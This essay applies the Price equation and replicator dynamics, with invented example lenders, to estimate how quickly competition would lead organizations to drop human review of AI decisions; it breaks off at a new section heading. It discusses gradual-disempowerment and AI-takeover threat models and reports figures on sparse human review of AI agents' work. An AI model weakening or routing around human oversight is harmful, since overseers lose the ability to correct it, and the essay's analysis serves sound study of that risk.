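# How Fast Organizations Would Drop Human Oversight: Estimates from the Price Equation and Replicator Dynamics

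## Competition, human oversight and the question of speed

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person checks, approves or can stop an AI system's action or output before it takes effect. Oversight takes money and time, so a number of writers on AI risk argue that competition will push organizations to give it up, because those that keep it will fall behind those that don't. These writers seldom estimate how fast this would happen, though the speed determines how much anyone can do about it. Evolutionary theory can help with such questions because it studies populations whose members differ, grow at different rates and pass on their traits. Two of its tools, the Price equation and the replicator equation, can use differences in growth to calculate how fast a population changes, provided someone can measure the inputs.

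### What oversight looks like and what it costs

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a developer's behalf. Under oversight, the agent waits for a developer to approve, edit or refuse any command that would delete files or push new code to a live website. Similarly, a bank might use an AI system to read loan applications, score the applicants and draft the decisions. The bank sends each offer or refusal only after a loan officer has looked through the file and signed it.

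In an invented example, an officer who costs the bank $50 an hour and spends 12 minutes on each file adds $10 to each decision, or $1 million a year on 100,000 applications. Delay is harder to put a dollar value on than wages. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate by the AI company Anthropic that sessions with its Claude models are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input. That figure probably overstates the delay caused by oversight, because human input can mean the next instruction as well as an approval. A developer can also run several sessions at once, and so may be working in one while another is idle.

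The delay from human review also matters more as AI gets faster. Pistillo and colleagues cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slow stages of a process limit the gain from speeding up the others. Suppose a job takes nine hours of work and one hour of review. Skipping the review saves a tenth of the time. If an AI system does the same work in 54 minutes, skipping the review saves more than half the time, cutting the job from 114 minutes to 54.

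An organization's *oversight level* is the share of its consequential AI actions, from 0 to 1, that a person reviews before they take effect. A bank whose officers sign off on every decision has a level of 1. If they review only large loans, which make up a fifth of decisions, the level is 0.2. An *oversight-shedding practice* is any change in how an organization works that lowers this level, such as raising the loan size that triggers a review, switching off a coding agent's approval prompts, or giving the reviewer's job to another AI system.

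Oversight levels here concern only consequential decisions, and Pistillo and colleagues find that people still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. They also estimate that people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside the leading AI companies. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and staff read about 50 of them. These figures don't measure oversight levels, because they count all activity, including routine steps, and because staff read a transcript only after the agent has acted.

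People can also sign off on decisions without reviewing them. If a loan officer signs forty files an hour unread, the bank's oversight level is 1 on paper but close to 0 in practice. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes counting how often people override actions that AI tools start in software operations, and checking whether loan underwriting becomes irreversible before anyone has substantively reviewed it.

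### The argument from competition

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any AI system seizing power, once machines do the work that all three now need people to do. In the economy, they expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, which would put a company with strict human oversight at a significant and possibly fatal competitive disadvantage. They describe other incentives to replace people: capital flows to businesses that can scale without them, human labour is subject to taxes and rules that mostly don't apply to AI, and companies stop training people for tasks they expect to automate. They write that those who resist these pressures "will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

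The paper doesn't specify how long "eventually" is. It proposes measurements that would help to find out, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the scale of AI spending that nobody supervises, but it leaves these to future research and reports no measured rate.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reaches a similar conclusion using biology. In a scenario he labels hypothetical, human overseers at first check AI outputs carefully. After months or years in which no corrections are needed, companies remove the checks "in the name of efficiency", and rivals then outcompete the companies and countries that hold out. His formal argument is that natural selection will act on AI agents because they vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He measures speed in generations, and points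 out that several generations of AI could fit into a few minutes. This doesn't tell us how quickly a bank would drop oversight, because a bank can replace its software every month and keep the same sign-off rule for twenty years.

His story also treats two processes as one, though they may move at different speeds. A company may drop its own checks, for example after a quiet year. The share of all business done under oversight can also shrink without any company changing its practice, when companies that keep their checks lose customers to laxer rivals.

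Later versions of the argument leave the same gap. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that a company which declines to replace its human managers with AI "courts immediate economic disadvantage", but doesn't say how large the disadvantage would be. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) gives a theorem that if the risk-adjusted cost of AI keeps falling, the cheapest division of work shifts toward AI or stays the same. The theorem holds human costs, organizational constraints and switching costs fixed, though the constraints and switching costs would do much to determine the pace. Ziekenoppasser-Powell (2026), in *Adopt or Be Undercut*, argues that rivals' lower costs progressively force companies to adopt AI. A company can adopt AI and still review everything the AI does, so even a measurement of how fast companies adopt AI would not show how fast they drop oversight.

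### Why the speed matters

Two industries could both end up with almost no human oversight, one after 3 years and the other after 100, and the competitive argument as it stands is consistent with both. A convenient way to measure the speed is to treat oversight as yes-or-no and track the *share dropped*, the share of all activity that takes place in organizations that have dropped oversight. A bank that does half of all lending therefore counts as half of the lending industry. The *transition time* is the time the share dropped takes to go from 10% to 90%.

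In the industry that drops oversight in three years, a parliament that needs four years to pass and enforce a rule would finish after the transition was over, and researchers could run perhaps three annual surveys during it. Over 100 years, regulators can try a rule, see it fail and write another, while insurers and courts build up a record of what went wrong in organizations without oversight. AI systems will also have changed so much by then that the original reason for dropping oversight may no longer hold.

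In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to Kulveit and colleagues, Tom Davidson argues that much of the work on gradual loss of human influence can be left for later. He says the danger of a sudden AI takeover, or of a coup that uses AI, may become clear only when it is too late, so that work has to be done in advance. But people can study a gradual loss of influence as it starts to happen, and respond better than they could today. They can also use powerful AI to help, as long as it isn't badly misaligned (working toward goals its users don't share). Davidson also expects coordination to be feasible because governments can regulate companies, and because there are few large AI companies and leading states, and they deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

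Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this argument and respond that coordination gets harder as the process goes on. Companies that profit from replacing people gain money, and with it influence over the laws and opinions that might have restrained them. AI may also give states an unprecedented hold over culture, which would make it harder for citizens to organize. Davidson, making the strongest case he can against his own view, adds that the people who would have to agree could number in the hundreds, that they may come to believe nothing is being lost, and that rival countries may be unable to verify each other's AI systems without exposing their own. In the comments under the essay, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that there is no obvious way to split the gains from cooperation.

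Companies may also fail to stop a problem they can see. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models companies that can all observe that automation cuts workers' income, and so reduces the spending the companies depend on. They still automate more than they would if they acted together. The model covers jobs and consumer demand rather than human oversight, and Davidson relies on governments as well as visibility, so it weakens his argument only where no regulator steps in.

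Jedlička (2026) objects from the other side, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that societies interpret what is happening to them, mobilize and fight back, and he expects paths that branch or reverse. For oversight, a reversal would mean that organizations bring back human review, for example after an accident or a lawsuit. The *reversion rate* is the yearly rate at which organizations that dropped oversight restore it. Jedlička does not estimate the size of such effects, and he says he means his historical analogies mainly as heuristics.

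Davidson's objection holds if people can learn and organize faster than oversight disappears, and the reply holds if their ability to coordinate decays first. Neither side gives numbers, though Davidson rightly asks his opponents to think concretely about how strong the pressure to compete is compared with people's self-interested reasons for keeping control. Answering this requires a way to measure selection among organizations.

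### Organizations as an evolving population

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions under which natural selection operates, none of which requires genes. The *population*, meaning the individuals whose success we compare, must vary in some *trait*. Individuals with different traits must survive and reproduce at different rates, and so differ in *fitness*, which is how much each contributes to the next generation. The trait must also be *heritable*, meaning that offspring resemble their parents.

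Let the population be the mortgage lenders of one country, all of which use AI to draft decisions, and let the trait be each lender's oversight level. A lender's fitness is the factor by which its activity grows over a period, so it is 1.1 if lending grows by a tenth in a year and zero if the lender closes. The Price equation can apply to lenders without offspring because, as Hendrycks notes, it requires only some similarity between one iteration and the next. A lender that survives the year serves as its own next iteration.

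Variation exists if some lenders review most decisions and others review few. If a law made every lender review every decision, and all of them obeyed, there would be no variation for selection to act on, however costly the reviews were.

Differential fitness exists if lenders with different oversight levels grow at different rates. The *selection gradient* is the slope of a lender's growth, relative to the average, against its oversight level. It is negative if lenders with more oversight grow more slowly, as the competitive argument predicts, though market selection is often weak. When organizations either keep oversight or drop it, the equivalent measure is the *selection coefficient*, which is the yearly growth rate of those that dropped it minus that of those that kept it. If those rates are 8% and 5%, the coefficient is 3 percentage points a year.

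The remaining quantity is the *heritability of a practice*, the slope used to predict an organization's later practice, or that of its offshoot, from the earlier one. If two lenders whose oversight levels differ by 0.20 this year will on average differ by 0.15 next year, the slope is 0.75. If lenders redrew their review rules at random every January, the slope would be zero, and the growth of last year's lax lenders would not help predict next year's oversight.

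Lewontin's conditions test whether selection operates at all, and Hendrycks uses them this way for AI agents. He counts retention, his name for the resemblance between versions, as satisfied by any similarity. Estimating the rate of change also requires knowing how much lenders differ, how steeply growth changes with the practice, and how well the practice persists. The estimate must also include the other process Hendrycks describes, in which organizations change their own rules. The Price equation separates the two processes, with a *selection term* for some organizations growing faster than others and a *transmission term* for organizations changing their own practices. The replicator equation converts a selection coefficient into a transition time.

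### Published estimates and the nearest work

Searches of the preprint literature found no estimate of how fast competition removes human oversight from organizations, although one could exist in a consultancy's report or a trade journal. The closest work in method is *From Firms to Computation* (2025), a paper on AI governance that applies the Price equation to economic organizations, but it tracks average performance, not oversight. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the Price equation for a population of AIs and shows that average fitness need not rise over time unless mutation is rare. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews evolutionary models of when people hand decisions to AI and whether the results are good.

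Alpay, Kilictas and colleagues (2025) come closer to giving a timetable in *Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation*. They simulate how tasks pass from a worker to AI tools, starting from 2025. When the allocation stops changing, people still supervise and do some of the work. But the payoffs are assumed, and the model tracks tasks rather than organizations. It also assumes that a task never returns to the worker once it has moved to AI.

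One paper, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), does give a yearly rate, putting the loss of institutional capability at 8% a year. It bases this figure largely on studies of outsourcing and staff turnover, and calls it conservative compared with a measured 10–15% decline in people's ability to correct AI decisions. Elsewhere, however, it describes that decline as monthly. This is a large slip, because capability that falls 8% a year takes about eight years to halve, while a 10% monthly decline halves it in under seven months.

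Most actual observations come from the AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents led under 1% of AI research and development at Anthropic in February 2026 and 26% in August 2026, and that leading companies expect AI to develop its own successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028. Those figures cover a few companies that build the technology and report on themselves. They also measure who leads the work, and a person may still review work led by AI.

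## The Price equation: splitting the change in average oversight into two parts

George Price published his equation in the early 1970s. If the average oversight level of a country's mortgage lenders fell over a year, the equation would split the fall into a selection term, which measures the effect of business moving to lax lenders, and a transmission term, which measures the effect of lenders relaxing their own rules.

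### The derivation

Lender i starts the year with a share qᵢ of all lending and an oversight level zᵢ. Over the year its lending grows by a factor wᵢ and its oversight level changes by Δzᵢ, to zᵢ′. A bar marks an average that weights each lender by its share at the start of the year:

z̄ = Σ qᵢzᵢ and w̄ = Σ qᵢwᵢ

The average growth factor w̄ is also the growth factor of the whole industry. A lender that outgrows the industry gains share, and a slower one loses it, so lender i ends the year with the share

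qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ / w̄

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, begins with the definition of the change, which is the new average minus the old one:

Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Writing zᵢ′ as zᵢ + Δzᵢ and collecting terms gives

Δz̄ = Σ (qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σ qᵢ′Δzᵢ

This is already the Price equation. The sum containing (qᵢ′ − qᵢ) holds every lender's oversight level fixed and lets only the shares move, so it is the selection term. The sum containing Δzᵢ adds up the changes that lenders made to their own levels, so it is the transmission term. The form that most textbooks print comes from replacing qᵢ′ with qᵢwᵢ/w̄. The selection term becomes

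Σ qᵢ(wᵢ/w̄ − 1)zᵢ = (Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − w̄z̄) / w̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of growth times oversight, minus the product of their averages. It is negative when lenders with more oversight tend to grow more slowly. The transmission term becomes Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ / w̄, or E(wΔz)/w̄, where E stands for the same activity-weighted average. Altogether:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

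Nothing in these steps assumes anything about why lenders grow or why they change their rules.

The selection term has a second form that is more useful for estimating a rate. The slope of a best-fitting straight line is the covariance divided by the variance. If we measure each lender's growth relative to the industry's, as w/w̄, the slope of growth on oversight is the selection gradient β, and so

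selection term = β × Var(z)

Var(z) is the average squared distance of the lenders' oversight levels from the mean. If every lender reviewed the same share of its decisions, the variance would be zero, and so would the selection term. Lenders could still grow at very different rates, but business would only move between lenders with the same level of oversight. Because oversight levels lie between 0 and 1, their variance can't exceed 0.25, which it reaches when half of all activity has full oversight and half has none. So selection can move the average by at most a quarter of β in one period.

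This works even if the straight line fits poorly. Gardner (2020) points out in *Price's equation made clear* that the slope of the best-fitting line times the variance gives the correct selection term even when the true relation is curved.

Fisher's fundamental theorem from biology is the special case of the Price equation in which the trait is fitness itself, here the growth rate. Replacing z with w turns the selection term into Var(w)/w̄, so selection alone raises average growth by an amount that depends on how much growth rates differ. Because the theorem covers only growth, it gives no information about oversight.

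### Three lenders, one year

Take three invented lenders, Ash, Birch and Cedar, with the following figures.

| Lender | Share of lending | Oversight level | Growth factor | New share | New oversight level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.500 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.484 | 0.80 |
| Birch | 0.300 | 0.50 | 1.04 | 0.302 | 0.45 |
| Cedar | 0.200 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.213 | 0.10 |

The average oversight level at the start is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.620. The industry grows by a factor of 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 1.04 + 0.2 × 1.10 = 1.032. With the new shares and levels, the average at the end is 0.545, a fall of 0.075.

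The average of growth times oversight is 0.450 + 0.156 + 0.022 = 0.628, and the product of their averages is 1.032 × 0.620 = 0.640, so the covariance is about −0.012. Dividing it by average growth, 1.032, gives a selection term of −0.011.

For the transmission term, Ash contributes 0.5 × 1.00 × (−0.10) = −0.050 and Birch contributes 0.3 × 1.04 × (−0.05) = −0.016. Cedar contributes nothing because it didn't change its rules. Dividing the total, −0.066, by 1.032 gives −0.064.

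Selection accounts for about 15% of the fall in oversight, and the lenders' own decisions account for the other 85%. Ash's decision to cut its reviews from 90% to 80% lowered the average about four times as much as a year of faster growth by laxer rivals did. The proportions come from invented figures, but they illustrate why we need to measure Hendrycks's two processes separately: companies dropping their own checks, and laxer companies outgrowing stricter ones.

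Competition may matter a lot even when the selection term is small. Ash's managers may have cut reviews because they saw Cedar taking customers, but the cut would still count as transmission. Frank stresses that the transmission term includes everything except the change in shares. The effects of a new law, a copied practice, a software update and a clerical mistake would all be part of it.

The variance in this example is 0.0976, so β is about −0.118. On the fitted line, a lender with an oversight level 0.1 lower than another's would have a growth factor higher by about 1.2% of the industry average. With that slope, the selection term can lower average oversight by at most about 0.029 a year.

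Frank also gives an alternative split, which brings in the heritability of the practice:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′)/w̄ + E(Δz)

Here the covariance uses the oversight levels at the end of the year, and the remaining term is the unweighted average change in level. If a lender's later level is related to its growth only through its earlier level, then Cov(w, z′) equals Cov(w, z) times the heritability. Each 0.4 difference in oversight among the three lenders at the start of the year is a 0.35 difference at the end, so the heritability is 0.875. The selection part shrinks from −0.0115 to −0.0100, and the average change in level is −0.065. If the heritability were zero, Cedar's faster growth would not have affected the new average. The heritability for real organizations has to be estimated from evidence.

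### Closures, mergers and new lenders

A lender that closes has a growth factor of zero. It still counts in the selection term, because the industry has lost its activity, but it drops out of the transmission term, where its change in oversight is multiplied by zero. A closed lender has no later oversight level to record, so this split handles closures more easily than the alternative, which would need that level.

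Suppose that Cedar's unreviewed loans go bad and it closes, while Ash and Birch behave as before. The selection term changes from −0.011 to +0.126. Ash and Birch still relax their rules, which lowers average oversight by 0.081, but the average rises overall from 0.620 to 0.666. A single failure of a lax lender can therefore outweigh several years of slow selection in favour of lax lenders, and data that cover only surviving organizations would omit that failure.

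A researcher has to choose how to count mergers. Frank allows a descendant to have several ancestors, each accounting for a fraction of it, so if Birch and Cedar merged, the researcher could divide the merged lender's activity between them.

New lenders are harder. The derivation assumes that everything in the later population descends from something in the earlier one. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*, a paper on relaxing this kind of requirement, treats such structural assumptions as the limit on the equation's scope. A start-up with no predecessor breaks the assumption. Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith extended the equation to cover such cases, and Frank gives a simplified version. If newcomers hold a fraction p of activity at the end of the year and have an average oversight level z̄*, then

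Δz̄ = (1 − p) × (selection term + transmission term) + p × (z̄* − z̄)

If a new lender that reviews nothing takes 5% of the market by the end of the year, the entry term is 0.05 × (0 − 0.620) = −0.031, nearly three times the effect of selection among the three existing lenders. Average oversight falls to 0.518 instead of 0.545.

The other solution is to assign the newcomer a parent, which makes sense if it is a spin-off. The total change is the same, but the split depends heavily on the choice of parent. If the newcomer counts as Cedar's offspring, Cedar's line has grown very fast, and the selection term becomes −0.037. If it counts as Ash's offspring because former Ash employees founded it, the selection term becomes +0.003 and the transmission term becomes −0.105, slightly more than the whole fall of 0.102. Anyone who publishes a split for an industry with many start-ups should state how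 they treated new entrants.

### Teams within firms, firms within industries

A lender's oversight level is itself an average over its teams, so its change over the year has its own Price equation. Price used this to nest one population inside another. Substituting each firm's equation into the industry's transmission term gives

Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ)/w̄ + E[Covⱼ(wᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ)]/w̄ + E[wᵢⱼΔzᵢⱼ]/w̄

where i labels firms and j labels the teams inside them. The three terms are selection between firms, selection between teams within firms, and changes that teams make to their own practices. Biologists use the same nesting for individuals within groups, and *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) cites work that uses it to analyze genetic and cultural factors together.

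The extra level can show that a firm's oversight fell without any of its teams changing how they work. Suppose Ash has a branch team that reviews every decision and handles 80% of its loans, and an online team that reviews half of its decisions and handles the other 20%. Over the year, Ash moves work online until the branch team handles 60% and the online team 40%. Ash's oversight level falls from 0.9 to 0.8, as in the table, though both teams work as before. Of the industry's 0.064 in transmission, 0.048 now counts as selection between teams. This leaves only Birch's 0.015 as a change of practice, if Birch's teams did change their rules. A survey asking Ash's teams whether they had relaxed their reviews would miss the fall in its oversight. The word "selection" can mislead at this level, because Ash's managers, rather than its customers, may have decided which team grew.

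The nesting also extends upwards to industries. If software companies review little of what their AI systems do, hospitals review nearly all of what theirs do, and software grows faster, then average oversight across the economy falls. This would happen even if oversight did not affect growth within either industry. Anyone estimating how competition affects oversight should therefore compare firms within an industry before pooling industries.

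*From Firms to Computation*, by Michael Harré of the University of Sydney, applies the multilevel form to firms that use AI agents. It splits selection within groups into four covariances. Two relate fitness to performance, one among people and one among AI systems. The other two are cross terms, which relate people's fitness to the performance of the AI systems they work with, and AI systems' fitness to the performance of the people they work with. A person's fitness might be a promotion rate or control over a budget, and an AI system's might be how often the firm deploys it or how much computing power it gets. A positive cross term could mean that people who get ahead have access to better AI.

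This version needs changes before anyone could use it to measure oversight. It has no term for people or AI systems that change their own behaviour, so it leaves out the largest part of the three-lender example. Its group averages give a team of three the same weight as a department of 3,000. The cross terms also don't follow from the derivation above, which relates each unit's growth to its own trait. They would follow if each unit were a human–AI pair whose fitness and performance were the sums of its members'.

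Harré models competition between sets of rules inside organizations and counts monitoring, by people and by software, as part of a rule set's cost. A rule set spreads if it improves performance by more than it costs, so human review could spread if it prevented enough expensive mistakes. He assigns no measured values to the costs or the benefits.

The paper's empirical part consists of narrative case studies of trading firms, Amazon's scheduling software, the body that coordinates internet domain names, and Maine lobster fishing. Harré doesn't estimate a covariance in any of them. In the Amazon case, an algorithm gave workers shifts less than eight hours apart, and the company eventually abandoned the system. Harré interprets this as selection against bad rules, but if the units are companies, it would be transmission, because Amazon changed its own practice and didn't lose its place to a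 rival. His first open question is how to measure the cross terms with real organizational data.

### Can an identity explain anything?

The Price equation follows from definitions, so it balances for any figures you put into it. Matthijs van Veelen, an economist at the University of Amsterdam, and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you have to score one more goal than your opponent. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield wrote that people who use it can mistakenly think they have built a model.

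Frank quotes both attacks and replies that he himself called the equation a mathematical tautology in 1995. He argues that much of mathematics consists of rewriting the same thing in a form that is easier to work with. Gardner answers the football joke by saying that a child learning the game does need someone to tell her that the aim is to score more goals than the other team. He thinks the equation defines selection and that prediction requires models with more assumptions. His main evidence is a long dispute over whether altruism evolved through benefits to relatives or benefits to groups, which he says the equation largely resolved by showing that both sides were dividing up the same covariance. Van Veelen and colleagues deny that the two accounts are equivalent.

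Frank and Gardner have the better case on this point, at least for oversight. Although the equation doesn't predict anything, it prevents the easy mistake of blaming the whole fall in average oversight on the growth of lax lenders. In the three-lender example, that mistake would overstate selection more than sixfold.

Van Veelen's more damaging objection concerns β. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price had a related worry. He wrote to the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1973 that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it didn't distinguish selection pressure from properties of the population. Writing the selection term as β × Var(z) separates the two, with β as the pressure and the variance as the property of the population, but only if β stays the same when the population changes.

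The Price equation can balance perfectly even when it uses the wrong model of fitness. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, Van Veelen simulated 2,500 parents at each of eleven trait values from 0 to 1. In one simulation, fitness rose with the square of the trait, and the true linear coefficient was zero. A straight-line fit still gave a slope of 0.984, and the equation balanced. He concludes that each statistical model of fitness has its own Price-like equation, and that researchers have to use the ordinary tests for choosing between models to decide which equation is meaningful. A slope that changes with the make-up of the population is a sign that the model is wrong.

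The three lenders have this problem too. Oversight drops by 0.4 from Ash to Birch and again from Birch to Cedar, but the growth factor rises by 0.04 in the first step and 0.06 in the second. The estimate of β lies between the slopes for these two steps, and it would change if Birch and Cedar did most of the lending.

Omitted causes matter more for the competitive argument. Suppose that Cedar grows fast because it has the best phone app, and that its light reviews don't affect its growth. The measured β is still −0.118, and selection still lowers average oversight by 0.011 that year, because business did move to a lender that reviews little. But once Ash copies the app, the effect disappears. Van Veelen (2024), in *The Generalized Price Equation*, shows that, in general, the measured slope equals the trait's own effect plus the omitted trait's effect, scaled by how closely the two traits go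 together. Frank's remedy is to add the omitted trait to the regression, which he regards as a natural extension of the equation. Van Veelen would agree to the regression, provided that researchers use statistical tests, not the equation, to choose what goes into it.

Having data on the whole population doesn't remove the uncertainty either. Van Veelen gives an example with two parents, one with a gene and two offspring, the other without the gene and with no offspring. The slope is exactly 2, but it is a worthless estimate of the gene's effect because chance could easily have produced it. *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, a workshop report, likewise warns that chance can inflate the covariance. A regulator with complete records for three lenders would know exactly how oversight changed last year but very little about how much oversight slows growth.

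### Why the equation can't be run forward

Suppose the regulator wants to predict next year's average. She has the new average of 0.545, and she assumes that β will stay at −0.118. She still needs the new variance, which she can't get from the average or from the Price equation for the average. She can calculate it from the individual lenders' shares and levels. It is 0.076, down from 0.098, mainly because Ash has moved closer to the others. If she used the old variance, she would overstate next year's selection term by more than a quarter. *The generalized Price equation* (2020) extends the method from averages to other population statistics, so she could write a similar equation for the variance, but she would need more information about the distribution to use it. To predict the average, she would also have to know how much Ash and Birch will relax their rules next year.

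Biologists call this problem dynamic insufficiency, and critics have often criticized the equation for it. Frank and van Veelen agree that this criticism is misplaced. The Price equation is an identity, so only the assumptions added to it can be sufficient or insufficient for a forecast. With the same assumptions, it gives the same forecast as any other method.

Chance complicates the estimate when there are few organizations. In another of van Veelen's examples, one parent lacks a gene and has either no offspring or two, with equal probability. The other has the gene and has either one offspring or three, also with equal probability. Putting the average slope and the average fitness into the Price equation gives a predicted rise of 0.167 in the gene's share, but the true average rise over the four possible outcomes is 0.233. The discrepancy disappears in very large populations, but an industry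 with three lenders is too small for that.

Forecasting is much simpler when oversight is yes-or-no. If x is the share of activity in organizations that have dropped oversight, the variance is x(1 − x), so the average determines the variance. If, in addition, no organization changes its practice and the two groups' growth rates stay fixed, each year's x determines the next year's.

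## The replicator equation: from a growth advantage to a transition time

The replicator equation describes how the shares of competing types change when the types grow at different rates. Biologists use it for strains of bacteria and variants of a virus. If oversight is yes-or-no, the two types are organizations that keep it and organizations that have dropped it. A constant growth advantage then determines how long the faster-growing type takes to replace the other.

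### From two growth rates to an S-shaped curve

Suppose that no lender changes its practice, and that lending grows at a constant rate a among lenders that have dropped oversight and b among those that keep it. If the two groups start with lending of D₀ and K₀, then after t years they have

D = D₀e^(at) and K = K₀e^(bt)

The share dropped is x = D/(D + K). It is easier to work with the *odds*, x/(1 − x), which equal D/K, the lax group's lending divided by the strict group's. Taking the natural logarithm gives

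ln(x/(1 − x)) = ln(D₀/K₀) + (a − b)t

The difference a − b is the selection coefficient s, so the log-odds rise by s every year. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* uses the same steps to predict from growth rates how two cancer cell lines will compete, assuming the lines don't interact.

Differentiating both sides with respect to time turns the left side into (dx/dt)/(x(1 − x)) and the right side into s. Rearranging gives the replicator equation for two types:

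dx/dt = s x(1 − x)

This is the selection term of the Price equation, β times the variance, which is x(1 − x) for a yes-or-no trait. Moving from an oversight level of 0 to 1 lowers a lender's growth rate by s, so over a short interval β is −s times the length of the interval. Average oversight, which is 1 − x, therefore falls at the rate s x(1 − x), as fast as x rises. The transmission term is zero because no lender changes its practice. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (Cremer, Melbinger and colleagues, 2019) makes the same translation for microbes by scoring each cell 1 or 0. Frank notes that Price first published his equation for the frequency of a gene and published the more abstract version later.

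Starting from a share x₀, the solution is

x(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − x₀)/x₀) e^(−st))

This is a logistic curve, which is flat at first, steep in the middle and flat again at the end. With s = 0.05, the share that has dropped oversight rises by about 0.05 percentage points a year when it is at 1%, and by 1.25 points a year when it is at 50%.

A similar forecast is possible for graded levels of oversight, though it needs more data. Karev, in *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection*, shows that the starting mix and each type's growth are enough to calculate the mix at any later date. In the simplest case, you multiply each type's starting share by its accumulated growth and rescale the results to sum to 1. If Ash, Birch and Cedar kept their first-year growth factors for ten years and never changed their rules, average oversight would fall from 0.620 to 0.495, and Cedar would become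 the largest of the three.

The transition time depends on s, the difference between the growth rates, rather than on their ratio. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, criticizes biologists' habit of dividing one growth rate by the other. Lax lenders that grow at 8% beside strict ones at 5% have an s of 0.03, and so do lax lenders that grow at 53% beside strict ones at 50%, so both would take equally long to displace their rivals. But the ratios of their growth rates are 1.6 and 1.06, which would make the first advantage look ten times as large as the second.

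Annual accounts report growth over a whole year, but the equation uses a continuous rate, so the figures have to be converted. *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution*, a study of bacteria that live inside insect cells, uses a version of the equation for separate periods, in which the odds are multiplied each period by the ratio of the two growth factors. The continuous rate s is the natural log of that ratio. Growth factors of 1.08 and 1.05 give an s of ln(1.08/1.05), or 0.028, which is close to their difference of 0.03. With factors of 3 and 1.5, the difference is 1.5 but s is only 0.69.

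### How long the transition takes

At a share of 10% the odds are 1 to 9 and the log-odds are −2.197. At 90% they are 9 to 1 and +2.197. The log-odds have to rise by 4.39 between the two, and they rise by s a year, so

transition time = 2 ln 9 / s = 4.39 / s

*The Canadian VirusSeq Data Portal and Duotang* (Gill, Jia and colleagues, 2024) gives the same rule for variants of the Covid-19 virus. By that rule, a variant with an advantage of 0.1 a day goes from 10% to 90% in 44 days.

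| s per year | Growth in the odds each year | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | × 1.01 | 240 | 439 |
| 0.05 | × 1.05 | 48 | 88 |
| 0.5 | × 1.65 | 4.8 | 8.8 |
| 2 | × 7.39 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The second column shows that fast transitions require large growth advantages. If strict lenders did not grow, lax lenders would have to expand their lending more than sevenfold in a year for s to be 2. A three-year transition requires an s of about 1.5, so the odds more than quadruple every year. A 100-year transition requires an advantage of only 4.4 percentage points. Selection alone could therefore remove oversight within a few years only if strict organizations were collapsing or lax ones were growing as fast as successful start-ups. Among established companies, a change that fast would have to come mostly from companies changing their own practices.

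Viruses do reach such speeds. *Observation delays can bias inference of selective advantage in evolutionary competition* (Valaška and Boďová, 2026) plots the log-odds of Covid-19 variants in the United Kingdom, and the middle part of each replacement is close to a straight line. The slope was 0.107 a day when Delta replaced Alpha and 0.237 a day when Omicron replaced Delta, which correspond to transition times of 41 and 19 days.

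They also show that a straight line can have the wrong slope. If records of one type arrive later than records of the other, the delay can change the slope when growth rates vary, though not when both are constant. Suppose a regulator receives lax lenders' figures a year late, and a recession cuts every lender's growth by 5 points. In the first year of the recession, the regulator would compare lax lenders' growth from before the recession with strict lenders' growth during it, so a 3-point advantage would look like 8 points.

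The starting share affects the transition time much less than s does. With s = 0.05, the share of organizations that have dropped oversight takes 136 years to go from 1% to 90%, and 182 years if it starts at 0.1%. Each tenfold cut in the starting share adds about 46 years, because the time depends on the logarithm of the starting odds. A tenfold error in s would turn 136 years into either 14 or 1,360. Measuring the growth advantage is therefore more important for predicting the date than counting the organizations that have already dropped oversight.

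But when the starting share is small, little seems to happen for a long time. At s = 0.05, going from 0.1% to 10% takes 94 years, longer than going from 10% to 90%. The equation is also least reliable during this period, because it leaves out chance. If the only lender without oversight closes after a fraud, x falls to zero and the process has to start again, however large the advantage was.

*Incorporating genetic selection into individual‐based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* describes how modellers of drug resistance can avoid simulating the slow start. They can simulate two or three years of spread at fairly high frequencies, where chance matters less, and extrapolate the straight line to the whole process. This works only if the resistant type's advantage stays the same as it becomes common. There are good reasons to doubt that the advantage of dropping oversight would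 stay the same as more organizations drop it.

### An advantage that depends on what rivals do

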